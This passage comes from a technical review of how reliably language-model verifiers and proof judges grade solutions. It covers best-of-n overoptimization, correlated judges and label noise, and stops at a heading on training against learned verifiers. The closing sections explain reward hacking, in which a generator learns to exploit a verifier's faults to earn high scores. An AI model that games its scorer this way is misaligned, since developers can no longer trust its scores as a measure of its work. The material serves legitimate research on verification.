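The full study covers 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks with checkable answers, from school mathematics and logic puzzles to science questions. Lu and colleagues compared the gains when the 21 post-trained models checked their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. Gains were smallest for self-checking, slightly larger within a family and largest across families. Models that solved more problems accepted more of their own wrong solutions, and their gains from self-checking were no larger than those of weaker models.

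A verifier's errors seem to depend partly on how closely the solutions it checks resemble its own. Lu and colleagues represented solutions as vectors and measured how similar two models' vectors were. Verifiers accepted more wrong solutions when the generator's solutions were more similar to their own, and across model families the gain from verification fell as similarity rose. Presumably the same errors in what a model has learned affect both how it solves a problem and how it checks a solution.

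Strong models may also find few errors when they check their solutions, because they already checked their work while writing them. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Qwen3 and DeepSeek were also the families that gained almost nothing from checking their solutions again. These phrases don't prove that the models did any useful checking, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

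The theorem-proving experiment described earlier, in which Gemini models judged each other's proofs more accurately than their own, fits this pattern. DeepSeekMath-V2 is an exception, but it was trained to find real faults, and the models in the 37-model study had no comparable training.

Lu and colleagues found larger gains from verifiers on school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on knowledge. A filled-in Sudoku grid is quick to check even if it took a long time to find, whereas checking a claim about chemistry takes much the same knowledge as answering the question. They did not find the same advantage on matrix multiplication, where checking offers no shortcut either. None of the nine benchmarks asks for a proof. A proof checker doesn't have to find the idea, but it still has to follow every step.

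### Shortcuts in the test sets

A verifier can get a good score on a test set without checking any mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues showed this with a simple rule on 292 test proofs from the Open Proof Corpus. The rule labels a proof incorrect if the problem contains the word "triangle". Otherwise, it labels the proof correct if the text contains a line of three hyphens and incorrect if it doesn't. The rule was right 65.07% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4.1 (61.4%) and Qwen3-8B (64.4%).

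In this corpus, the word "triangle" predicts a wrong proof because language models often get geometry proofs wrong. Three hyphens predict a correct proof because OpenAI's reasoning models, which habitually use them to separate sections, wrote more correct proofs than the other models.

Mahdavi and colleagues trained a small classifier on embeddings of the problems and proofs. It scored 75.34%, nearly five points above Claude Sonnet 4, even though it had no way to follow an argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best language model in that comparison, scored 85.4%, about ten points above the classifier.

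Mahdavi and colleagues built a second test from 19 competition problems with numerical answers. For each problem, they collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers from the same models. A verifier that guesses from the topic or the model's habits gets a precision of 50% on this set, so any higher precision has to come from the content of the solution.

They then trained Qwen3-30B to give the right verdict on roughly 3,000 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, once with the corpus's prompt, which allows minor errors, and once with a strict prompt that requires a justification for every step. They tested both models on the balanced set and on 204 proofs from 2025 competitions, few of which were correct. Each final verdict was the majority of five verdicts.

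| Prompt | Precision on proofs | Recall on proofs | Precision on final answers | Recall on final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgiving, before training | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Forgiving, after training | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Strict, before training | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |
| Strict, after training | 49.7% | 95.8% | 66.3% | 22.7% |

With the forgiving prompt, training more than doubled precision on proofs. Precision on final answers rose by about two points, which is within the variation between runs. Half the solutions in the final-answer set have right answers, so the false positive rate can also be calculated from the table. Before training, the verifier accepted about 67% of solutions with right answers and 44% of those with wrong answers. Afterwards, it accepted about 17% and 10%. It became much stricter but only slightly better at telling right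 from wrong, since the ratio of these acceptance rates, t/f, rose from 1.5 to 1.7.

Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, and to accept fewer solutions. Some of the drop in recall may be legitimate, because a solution can have the right answer and a faulty argument. But this can't explain why precision stayed flat.

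On proofs, the untrained model had higher precision with the strict prompt than the trained model had with either prompt. For the larger GPT-OSS-120B, switching from the forgiving to the strict prompt raised precision on proofs from 46.3% to 94.1% but cut recall from 99.2% to 45.1%. Reported precision therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

### Seven wrong proofs that GPT-5 accepted

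Mahdavi and colleagues tried using GPT-5 to grade many proofs quickly. GPT-OSS, a much weaker model, had written 24 proofs for each of the two hardest problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 proofs contained critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven of them. Its accuracy was therefore 41 out of 48, or 85.4% (the paper reports 87.2%), but its precision was zero because none of the proofs it accepted were correct.

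Neither giving GPT-5 a reference solution nor taking a majority of five verdicts fixed the problem. The false positive rate in this small sample is 14.6%. At that rate, if 5% of candidate proofs were correct, only about 27% of the proofs GPT-5 accepted would be correct, even if it accepted every correct one. Leading models were more than 90% accurate on ProofBench, another proof-grading benchmark, which has easier problems on average and a larger share of correct proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues (ICML 2026) conclude that difficult or high-stakes proofs still need human review.

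### Recent tests against human grades

IMO-GradingBench (Luong et al., 2025) pairs 1,000 model-written proofs of 30 olympiad-style problems with expert grades from 0 to 7. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) uses it to test whether inexpensive open models can replace leading ones as judges. Every judge saw a reference solution, and a grade of 6 or 7 counted as a pass. The experts passed 34.1% of the proofs, so a judge that failed every proof would be right 65.9% of the time.

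The table shows three open models and two ways of combining them. The last two columns follow from Grayzel's figures, and the last one assumes that the same error rates hold when only 5% of proofs are correct.

| Judge | Recall | Precision | Wrong proofs accepted | Precision at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.3% | 64.0% | 27.8% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 71.6% | 18.2% | 20% |
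| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.2% | 81.5% | 9.6% | 31% |
| Majority of the three | 91.2% | 74.4% | 16.2% | 23% |
| All three must pass the proof | 77.7% | 85.5% | 6.8% | 37% |

The unanimous rule agreed with the human pass or fail decision on 87.9% of proofs. That is accurate enough to rank systems whose proofs are often correct, but on problems where only one proof in twenty is correct, most of the proofs the rule passes would be wrong.

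Grayzel also tested two leading models of spring 2026 on a random sample of 200 proofs. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human decision 85.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. GPT-OSS-120B agreed 87.5% of the time in its original run and averaged 85.1% over four runs, at about a hundredth of the price of Opus. A judge that failed every proof in this sample would have agreed 71.5% of the time. Grayzel concludes that the best inexpensive judges are no worse than the leading models at pass or fail decisions, but does not claim that they are better.

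That conclusion depends on the reference solution. In a study by Naik and colleagues, which Grayzel cites, inexpensive judges without a reference were about 10% less accurate than leading ones. A system choosing among proofs of a new theorem has no reference solution either.

Grayzel repeated the test on the 435 proofs of ProofBench. Requiring unanimity again gave higher precision than a majority vote, 88.7% against 78.6%. But the ranking of the three models by kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, reversed, with Gemma moving from last to first. A ranking of judges on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about which judge to use on another.

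Of the 45 wrong proofs that all three judges accepted on IMO-GradingBench, 32 were mostly correct but had a gap, with a human grade of 4 or 5 out of 7. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round these proofs up or down. The other 13 had a human grade of 3 or less.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng et al., 2026) uses a harder test. Experts took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted subtle errors, each meant to lower the grade by a set number of points. This produced 48 solutions with expert grades from 0 to 7. The paper measures agreement with these grades using a weighted kappa that penalises the square of the distance between two grades, so a four-point miss counts sixteen times as much as a one-point miss.

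Agreement between two human experts was 0.76. None of the 14 models that Ospanov and colleagues report on these solutions reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best score was 0.53. Some models were also consistently generous or harsh. With the same information and one grading per solution, Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.2 points too many on average, Gemini 3 Pro 1.4 too many, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.7 too few.

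This looks much worse than Grayzel's results, but the two tests measure different things. Grading on eight levels is harder than deciding whether a proof passes, and a single planted error in an otherwise correct solution is harder to detect than the flaws in a typical failed attempt. Forty-eight solutions to six problems are also too few for precise comparisons between models.

In the best remedy Ospanov and colleagues found, the model writes a defence of each possible grade, then judges the defences and spends more computation on the promising ones. This raised Gemini's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.30 to 0.57, but DeepSeek's only from 0.64 to 0.66. The procedure needs a reference solution, so it can't grade a proof of a new theorem.

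Training can also improve a verifier that works without a reference. In *ProofVerifier*, it raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model by about ten points on the paper's own test set and from 56.9% to 69.4% on ProofBench. ProofBench's proofs come from a different source, so the gain there is evidence that the model learned more than the quirks of its training data.

The 8-billion-parameter version was 76.8% accurate on a test set of 141 correct and 97 wrong proofs, but it accepted many of the wrong ones. It rejected 61.7% of the wrong proofs that relied on unjustified assumptions, 56.8% of those with gaps in the logic, and 55.6% of those that cited invented results. Combined with the overall accuracy, these rates imply that it accepts about 90% of correct proofs and 43% of wrong ones. If 5% of candidate proofs were correct, its precision would be about 10%.

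This verifier's accuracy also varied with writing style. It was 68.5% on a version of the test set written like a textbook, 67.5% on one written like a research article and 58.2% on one written like a mathematics forum. If the rewriting preserved the mathematics, a good verifier's accuracy should hardly have changed.

### Which way different verifiers err

Gupta and Joshi found that different kinds of verifiers tend to make different kinds of errors. Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, because a simple comparison treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different. On mathematics, their precision is at least 99% and their recall is 86% to 93%. On general science questions, recall falls to 35% to 58%.

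Language models that judge solutions usually accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one such judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. One exception is the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted 2.0% of wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong responses in that test were artificially corrupted, so they may have been easier to spot than real mistakes.

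Software tests also tend to accept too many programs. The original tests of MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, passed 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. Researchers who inspected such cases found that only about half of the programs were actually wrong, so the larger set also rejected some correct programs.

Designers can also partly control whether a judge errs by accepting wrong proofs or by rejecting correct ones. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B split each proof into steps, judge each step separately, and accept the proof only if every step passed. On ProofBench, precision rose from 73.6% to 89.4%, but recall dropped from 78.5% to 36.4%. Whether that is a good trade depends on the share of candidate proofs that are correct and on how hard it is to generate more.

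### Judges that share mistakes

If verdicts were independent, requiring two acceptances would solve most of the precision problem. With t/f = 19 and a base rate of 5%, precision is 50% after one acceptance and would be 95% after two.

In Grayzel's data, the judges' mistakes are far from independent. Gemma, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek accepted 27.8%, 18.2% and 9.6% of the 659 wrong proofs. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept about 0.5% of them, or three proofs, but all three accepted 45. The excess comes partly from the rounding of near-misses, which affects all three judges in the same way, and partly from proofs whose flaws are hard for any of them to detect.

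Gupta and Joshi cite a larger example from Kohli, who found that a panel of nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent judges. By the earlier formula for the effective number of correlated attempts, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44. More elaborate ways of combining the nine verdicts recovered at most 11% of what independent judges would have added. In a separate study, however, another method for correlated judges beat majority voting on most benchmarks.

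Repeated verdicts from a single judge also brought modest gains. Ospanov and colleagues graded each solution 16 times, and the most common grade agreed with the experts only about 5% better than a single grade. They sampled with very little randomness, so the 16 attempts were probably nearly identical. Grayzel's open models varied more between runs. When a proof was accepted only if GPT-OSS passed it in all three runs, the decision matched the human one 88.8% of the time, up from an average of 85.1% for single runs.

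A majority vote can also overrule a correct minority. Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that when GPT-OSS-120B analyzed a proof several times, at least one analysis had often found the mistake. When they had the model compare its analyses and choose the most convincing, precision on the 2025 competition proofs rose from 46.3% to 54.5%, but recall fell from 99.2% to 91.2%. The method did not help pick the best proof from a pool.

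A judge may also favour proofs by related models. Grayzel checked how DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded proofs by DeepSeek-R1, an older model from the same company. It was stricter than the human experts on proofs by all three generators, but least so on DeepSeek-R1's. The differences were only a few percentage points, too small to be conclusive in a sample of that size.

### Errors in the human labels

All these error rates treat the human grades as correct, but human graders sometimes disagree with each other. Judges of the Open Proof Corpus agree 90.4% of the time, and Mahdavi and colleagues treat this figure as the accuracy of a human grader. They point out that GPT-OSS-120B, at 87.7%, is already so close to it that the corpus can no longer separate strong verifiers.

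Agreement between graders is not the same as accuracy, though. If two graders make independent errors at the same rate, 90.4% agreement means each is right about 95% of the time. A perfect verifier would then score about 95% against one grader's labels. If graders tend to miss the same mistakes, each may be less accurate than that with the same rate of agreement.

When correct proofs are rare, random labeling errors can lower a good verifier's measured recall much more than its measured precision. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proofs are correct and graders mislabel 5% of all proofs at random. They mark 95 of the correct proofs and 45 of the wrong ones as correct. A perfect verifier accepts the 100 correct proofs, so its measured precision is 95%, but its measured recall is only 95 out of 140, or 68%. The verifier would therefore look far too strict.

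Labels on individual steps can be even noisier. Gupta and Joshi report errors in about 20% of the step labels in PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues collected.

Experts also differ over how many points to deduct for a flaw. The two annotators of the 48 olympiad solutions gave identical grades on 58% of them and grades within one point of each other on 85%. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 proofs on which the unanimous judges and the human grader had disagreed, without showing it either verdict. It agreed with the judges on 18 and with the human on 22. Its decision typically depended on a single technical question, such as whether an olympiad solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

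## Why picking from more candidates can pick worse ones

Precision is the fraction of accepted candidates that are correct, but best-of-n returns only the candidate with the highest score. That score tends to rise as the pool grows, and a scorer that is right about nearly every candidate can still be wrong about the few it scores highest.

### A scorer that is almost always right

Suppose a generator's proofs of some theorem fall into three groups, with invented shares and scores.

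| Kind of proof | Share of the generator's output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 0.90 |
| Ordinary wrong | 89.9% | 0.20 |
| Overrated wrong | 0.1% | 0.95 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, this scorer classifies 99.9% of proofs correctly, and 99% of the proofs it accepts are correct. It outperforms every proof judge described so far.

Best-of-n picks a correct proof when the pool contains at least one correct proof and no overrated one. The chance that a pool of n contains no overrated proof is 0.999^n. This includes the pools that contain only ordinary wrong proofs, which have probability 0.899^n, so

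chance that the pick is correct = 0.999^n − 0.899^n.

| n | Pick is correct | Pick is an overrated proof | Average score of the pick | Oracle best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.271 | 10.0% |
| 10 | 64.5% | 1.0% | 0.659 | 65.1% |
| 44 | 94.8% | 4.3% | 0.896 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.905 | 100.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 0.932 | 100.0% |

At small n, the main risk is that the pool contains no correct proof. Adding candidates quickly reduces this risk, to about 1% by n = 44, but beyond that each extra candidate does more harm than good. A pool of 1,000 holds about 100 correct proofs and, on average, one overrated proof, which is enough to outrank all the correct ones.

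The average score of the pick rises all the way down the table, so anyone who watched only the scores would think the picks were steadily improving. Overoptimization is researchers' term for a score continuing to rise while true quality falls.

### What decides the outcome at large n

Best-of-n picks from roughly the top 1/n of the generator's output, as ranked by the scorer. More candidates therefore help only while correct candidates outnumber wrong ones by a wide enough margin among the very highest scores. In the example, the top 0.1% consists entirely of wrong proofs, so the probability that best-of-n picks a wrong proof approaches 1 as n grows.

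A small change to the top scores removes most of the problem. If one in ten of the correct proofs also scores 0.95, the top group has ten correct proofs for every wrong one. When the system breaks ties at random, best-of-n accuracy peaks at about 96% near n = 50 and then settles at 91% instead of falling towards zero.

Ordinary tests can miss this difference. A test set of 238 proofs drawn from the generator in the example would contain no overrated proof 79% of the time, and the scorer would then get a perfect result.

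Random noise in the scores doesn't cause a fall by itself. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove this for a simple case in which quality and score both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ. Quality then splits into ρ times the score plus a remainder that is independent of the score. Selection looks only at scores, so the remainder averages out to zero, and

expected quality of the pick = ρ × expected highest score among n candidates.

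The expected highest score always grows with n, so the expected quality does too. With ρ = 0.5, selection gets half the gain of a perfect scorer at every n, and matching a perfect scorer that picks from ten candidates would take about 570. A simpler formula, n^(1/ρ²), gives 10,000, but Reddy M and Karmakar found that it overstates the requirement by up to 24 times at practical n. Noise means that selection needs more candidates for the same gain, but adding candidates lowers expected quality only if the scorer's errors concentrate at the top of the ranking.

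### How far best-of-n moves the output

Researchers often measure the strength of selection by how much it changes the distribution of outputs. If G(c) is the probability that the generator writes candidate c, and P(c) is the probability that the whole system returns it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / G(c)].

It is zero if selection changes nothing. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) contains a proof that, for best-of-n,

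KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the right-hand side, let u be an output's rank, the share of the generator's outputs that score lower. If no outputs tie, the rank of a random output is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, while the rank of the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over best-of-n outputs, which is log n − (n − 1)/n. It is smaller when many outputs share a score, because selection doesn't distinguish between them.

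With natural logarithms, the bound is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 for n = 10 and 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62 for n = 100. In the example with three groups, the actual divergences are smaller, 0.90 and 2.43, because the scorer gives every proof in a group the same score.

Each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 to the bound, so best-of-n applies gentle selection pressure. It can make any single output at most n times as likely as before. But a factor close to n is enough to matter for the overrated proofs, whose share of the picks rises from 0.1% at n = 1 to 9.5% at n = 100.

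### The first measurements

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter verifier did better on school math word problems as the pool grew to 400 solutions per problem, but worse beyond that. They suggested that the risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier eventually outweighs the benefit of a larger search. Using 100 solutions per problem, as they did in most experiments, gave most of the gain.

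As a remedy, they also tried letting the highest-ranked solutions vote on the final answer instead of returning the top solution. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 solutions and about 30 with 3,200.

The example shows why the number of voters has to grow with the pool. If the three highest-scoring candidates vote and all correct ones give the same answer, the correct answer has a majority as long as the pool contains at most one overrated candidate. That happens 99.5% of the time at n = 100, while the single top candidate is correct 90.5% of the time. At n = 1,000 the three-way vote is right only 74% of the time, because more pools contain two or more overrated candidates. A vote among the top thirty would almost never fail at n = 1,000.

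A vote also needs the correct answer to be common among the voters. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) compared a learned verifier with a vote among all 32 answers, on problems whose pools contained both right and wrong ones. In Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers to reach a target, the verifier chose correctly 92.9% of the time and the vote 38.8% where correct answers were a minority. On school word problems, the same verifier was more accurate than the vote where correct answers were a minority (38.3% against 19.3%) but less accurate where they were a majority (92.7% against 99.7%). A vote among the verifier's few top-ranked answers combines its ranking with agreement among answers, though like any vote it doesn't work for written proofs.

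Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, turned the rise and fall into a formula. Measuring true quality with human raters at every n would have been too expensive, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, stood in for the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels, selected responses with a proxy, and scored the picks with the gold model. For best-of-n, the gold reward followed

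R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

R is the gain over a single random response, and the constants α and β depend on the proxy. R rises until d = α/(2β), then falls, returning to zero at d = α/β. With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.83 at n = 10, peaks at 1.00 near n = 150, and falls to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000. The gain falls much more slowly here than in the example with three groups.

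Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. They attribute α mostly to noise in the proxy and β mostly to responses unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so selecting hard on them did less harm. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter generator and a 1.2-billion-parameter one peaked at almost the same divergence, even though the larger one started from better responses and had less to gain.

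The tasks were general instructions, not proofs or programs, and the "truth" was itself a language model that may share blind spots with the proxies. The set-up also leaves out labellers' mistakes, which a proxy trained on human labels would learn.

### How much pressure the training data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that includes it. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The scorer learns from M comparisons between pairs of responses, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to the current prompt. With divergence at most K,

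gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so no method can expect to do better than picking the best of those 2pM random draws, and the number of draws limits how good the best one is likely to be.

The useful divergence therefore grows like log(pM), where pM is the number of relevant comparisons. Best-of-n has a divergence of at most about log n − 1, so the number of candidates worth sampling grows roughly in proportion to pM. The gain grows very slowly. If every comparison were relevant, raising M from 3,000 to 300,000 would increase the maximum gain by about 24%.

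Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-of-logarithm form using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With up to 300,000 comparisons over 1,000 prompts, the form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It is still an upper bound on the gain, and a badly behaved scorer can fall far short of it. The theoretical model also treats responses as unrelated, while a real verifier can apply what it learned from one proof to a similar one.

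### Stopping at the first acceptable candidate

In the three-group example, the problem comes from always taking the highest score. If the system instead returns the first proof that scores above 0.5, it needs about ten proofs on average, and 99% of the proofs it returns are correct, however many it is allowed to try. The choice of threshold is critical, because a threshold of 0.92 would accept only overrated proofs.

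Korman tested stopping early, which means taking the first candidate that scores above a threshold. The verifier was the same small model, trained to write the reasoning that leads to a given answer. It scores a candidate by the average log-probability it assigns to each token of the candidate's reasoning, given the answer. On Countdown, stopping early reached 96.2% accuracy after about four draws on average, compared with 96.9% for the best of 32. On school word problems the figures were 75.2% and 76.5%. Korman tried a range of thresholds and compared them at equal numbers of draws, whereas a deployed system must choose one in advance. With pools of at most 32 candidates, the experiment shows that stopping early saves compute, but not that it keeps accuracy from falling.

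Stopping at the first candidate that passes a check also limits accuracy, because the check can accept wrong candidates. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied systems that write programs until one passes a set of tests. They accepted programs using the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks, then used much larger test suites to decide whether the accepted programs were correct. One accepted program was meant to keep only the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

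A system's accuracy can't exceed the share of its accepted programs that are correct, however many programs it samples. If a weak model's accepted programs are correct 85% of the time, it can't catch up with a strong model that is right 90% of the time on its first attempt. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that couldn't match GPT-4o, then a leading model, for this reason. Weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed the tests, mostly on tasks with poor tests.

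The share of returned programs that were wrong also grew with the number of attempts, even though each attempt is independent of the others. Easy tasks produce a passing program within a few tries, so the later attempts all go to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

The three-group example shows the same effect if half the problems are too hard for the generator, so that none of its proofs for them are correct but 0.1% are still overrated. The system returns the first proof that scores above 0.5, and gives up if it finds none within the allowed number of attempts. It gets a reward of 1 for a correct proof, −4 for a wrong one, and 0 for giving up. The average reward is 0.29 with up to 10 attempts, peaks at about 0.40 with 31, and falls to 0.28 with 100 and −0.79 with 1,000.

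Stroebl and colleagues found that, with the same penalty of four, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models they plotted. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to try at all. Wrong programs increased steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradually for Code Llama, and the researchers could not explain the difference. These were 2024 models writing short functions, so the limit of five attempts doesn't carry over to current systems, but the ceiling applies to any checker that sometimes accepts wrong work.

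### A learned scorer against execution

When the candidates are programs, a researcher can run them all and measure exactly how much worse a learned scorer's pick is than the best one. Reddy M and Karmakar did this in a very small setting. A program is a short sequence of operations on a whole number, drawn from six possibilities such as "add 1", "double" and "square". Each task has a hidden target program of four operations, and a candidate's reward is the share of eight input–output examples that it gets right. One selector runs the candidates and picks the one with the highest reward. The other is a simple statistical model fitted to 1,000 labelled random programs per task. It scores a program by the operations and adjacent pairs of operations it contains, without working out what the program returns.

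A single random program earned an average reward of 0.079, so both selectors started there. Averaged over 60 tasks, the reward from selecting by execution rose steadily to 0.831 at n = 2,048. With the learned scorer, the predicted reward of the selected programs rose throughout, but their true reward peaked near n = 512 and then fell to 0.104, not much better than picking at random.

The set-up is artificial in ways that favour this result. The candidates don't come from a language model, there are only about 46,000 possible programs, and the scorer is far cruder than any trained verifier. Selection by execution is also perfect by design, because the same examples select and grade the programs. The experiment shows that the curve Gao and colleagues found can appear when candidates are graded exactly, but it can't show where the peak lies for a real system.

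Reddy M and Karmakar then repeated the experiment with ten operations, about ten billion possible programs and 120 tasks. One of the ten predictions they had written down beforehand was that a weak scorer's picks would get worse again. Instead, the weak scorer levelled off, with a reward of 0.191 at n = 256 and 0.184 at n = 4,096, a difference within the noise. A stronger scorer, based on decision trees over 359 features of the program, kept improving, from 0.056 at n = 1 to 0.357 at n = 4,096.

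The stronger scorer still fell further behind execution as n grew. Its picks earned 94% as much reward as execution's picks at small n and 59% as much at n = 4,096. The weak scorer's share fell from 94% to 32%. A falling share means that selection falls further short of the reward available among the candidates, even when the picks aren't getting worse.

### Refitting the scorer on its own picks

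An overrated candidate is a problem because the scorer keeps overrating it. If someone checks the top picks and adds the results to the training data, the next version of the scorer should give lower ratings to candidates like the overrated ones.

In the six-operation world, each of ten rounds sampled 512 programs, ran the 32 that the scorer ranked highest, and refitted the scorer with those results included. The true reward of the top pick rose from 0.154 to 0.306, but with a fixed scorer it fell to 0.125. Refitting also did better in the ten-operation world, where the reward was 0.312 with refitting and 0.180 without it for the weak scorer, and 0.358 with refitting and 0.272 without it for the strong one.

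Checking the scorer's own top picks used labels efficiently. With 150 labels on its top picks, the scorer averaged 0.617 of the achievable reward across many pool sizes, compared with 0.595 for 1,500 labels on random programs. The advantage disappeared on real Python code, where the scorer had to judge problems it had not seen in training. There, 240 labels on top picks gave 0.144 and 720 random labels gave 0.170. Reddy M and Karmakar tested two explanations for the failure and ruled both out.

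A system that runs 32 of the 512 programs can return the best of those 32 without using the refitted scorer. Refitting is therefore most useful when checking is slow or expensive and the scorer has to rank many later candidates that nobody will check. For written proofs, the checks would be expert grades.

### Stronger judges and practical pool sizes

In the same paper's experiment closest to current practice, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 32 to 48 programs for each problem from MBPP and HumanEval. Two models judged the programs without running them, and their picks were scored against the real tests. When Haiku judged its own programs on MBPP, its picks earned 83.5% of the achievable reward at n = 2 and 72.9% at n = 32. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, the share fell from 85.5% to 82.1%, a drop that could be chance.

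The gap between the two judges supports the view that a better verifier can choose from more candidates before its picks get worse, but the evidence is limited. The pools had at most 32 candidates, and the comparison leaves out the half of the MBPP problems on which every program did equally well. The remaining problems were also easy for Sonnet, so the results don't show how well it would do on problems at the edge of its ability.

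Reddy M and Karmakar also searched the pools for programs that the judge overrated. In 13% of the problems where the programs differed in quality, Haiku gave at least 0.8 to a program that earned 0.2 or less on the tests. The researchers had not asked the generator for misleading code. When they did ask a model to write subtly wrong code that looked correct, most of the code was correct.

A stronger scorer doesn't guarantee good picks from a large pool either. On Python problems that the scorers had not seen in training, the decision-tree scorer's picks from large pools earned only about 5% of the achievable reward, little better than the 1.6% from a scorer that used only surface features. A scorer that judges a problem well can safely choose from more candidates than one that doesn't, so the safe pool size depends on both the problems and the scorer.

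Singhi and colleagues tested larger n. Judging by the compute used for its best result, their trained verifier peaked at or near their largest setting, 256 solutions with 32 judgments each, so there was no sign of a fall up to that point. Averaging the judgments may be part of the reason. But 256 is below the 400 solutions at which Cobbe and colleagues saw results start to fall.

Measuring the same curve for written proofs would be expensive, because someone has to grade the picks at every pool size.

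## Training a generator against a learned verifier

Reinforcement learning uses the verifier's scores to update the generator, which best-of-n leaves unchanged. The generator writes several candidates for a problem, the verifier scores them, and an update makes candidates like the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated generator then writes the next candidates. Best-of-n produces text that triggers a fault in the verifier only by chance, but reinforcement learning can reward such text at every update, so the generator writes more and more of it.

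The three-group generator from the previous section writes 10% correct proofs (score 0.90), 89.9% ordinary wrong proofs (0.20) and 0.1% overrated wrong proofs (0.95). A crude model of training multiplies each group's share by e^score at each update, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Updates | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Overrated wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 89.9% | 0.1% | 0.271 |
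| 10 | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.895 |
| 50 | 89.1% | 0.0% | 10.9% | 0.905 |
| 100 | 40.3% | 0.0% | 59.7% | 0.930 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.950 |

The first ten updates remove almost all the ordinary wrong proofs, and stopping there would leave an excellent generator. But the overrated proofs become more common relative to the correct ones at every update. They start out a hundred times rarer, and the log of the ratio rises by 0.05 per update, so they become as common as the correct proofs after about 92 updates (0.05 × 92 ≈ log 100). Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely, but updates compound, so training has no such limit.

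Reward hacking occurs when a trained model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted the score to measure. During training, the generator can gradually learn to exploit verifier faults that it almost never triggered at the start, because an update that rewards one proof also makes similar proofs more likely. Developers can retrain the verifier between rounds, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeekMath-V2, so that the generator doesn't train against the same faults throughout.

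Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The generator writes a group of candidates for one problem, and each candidate's reward r_i becomes an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every candidate in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the generator learns nothing from that group.

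### MiniMax's M2 run

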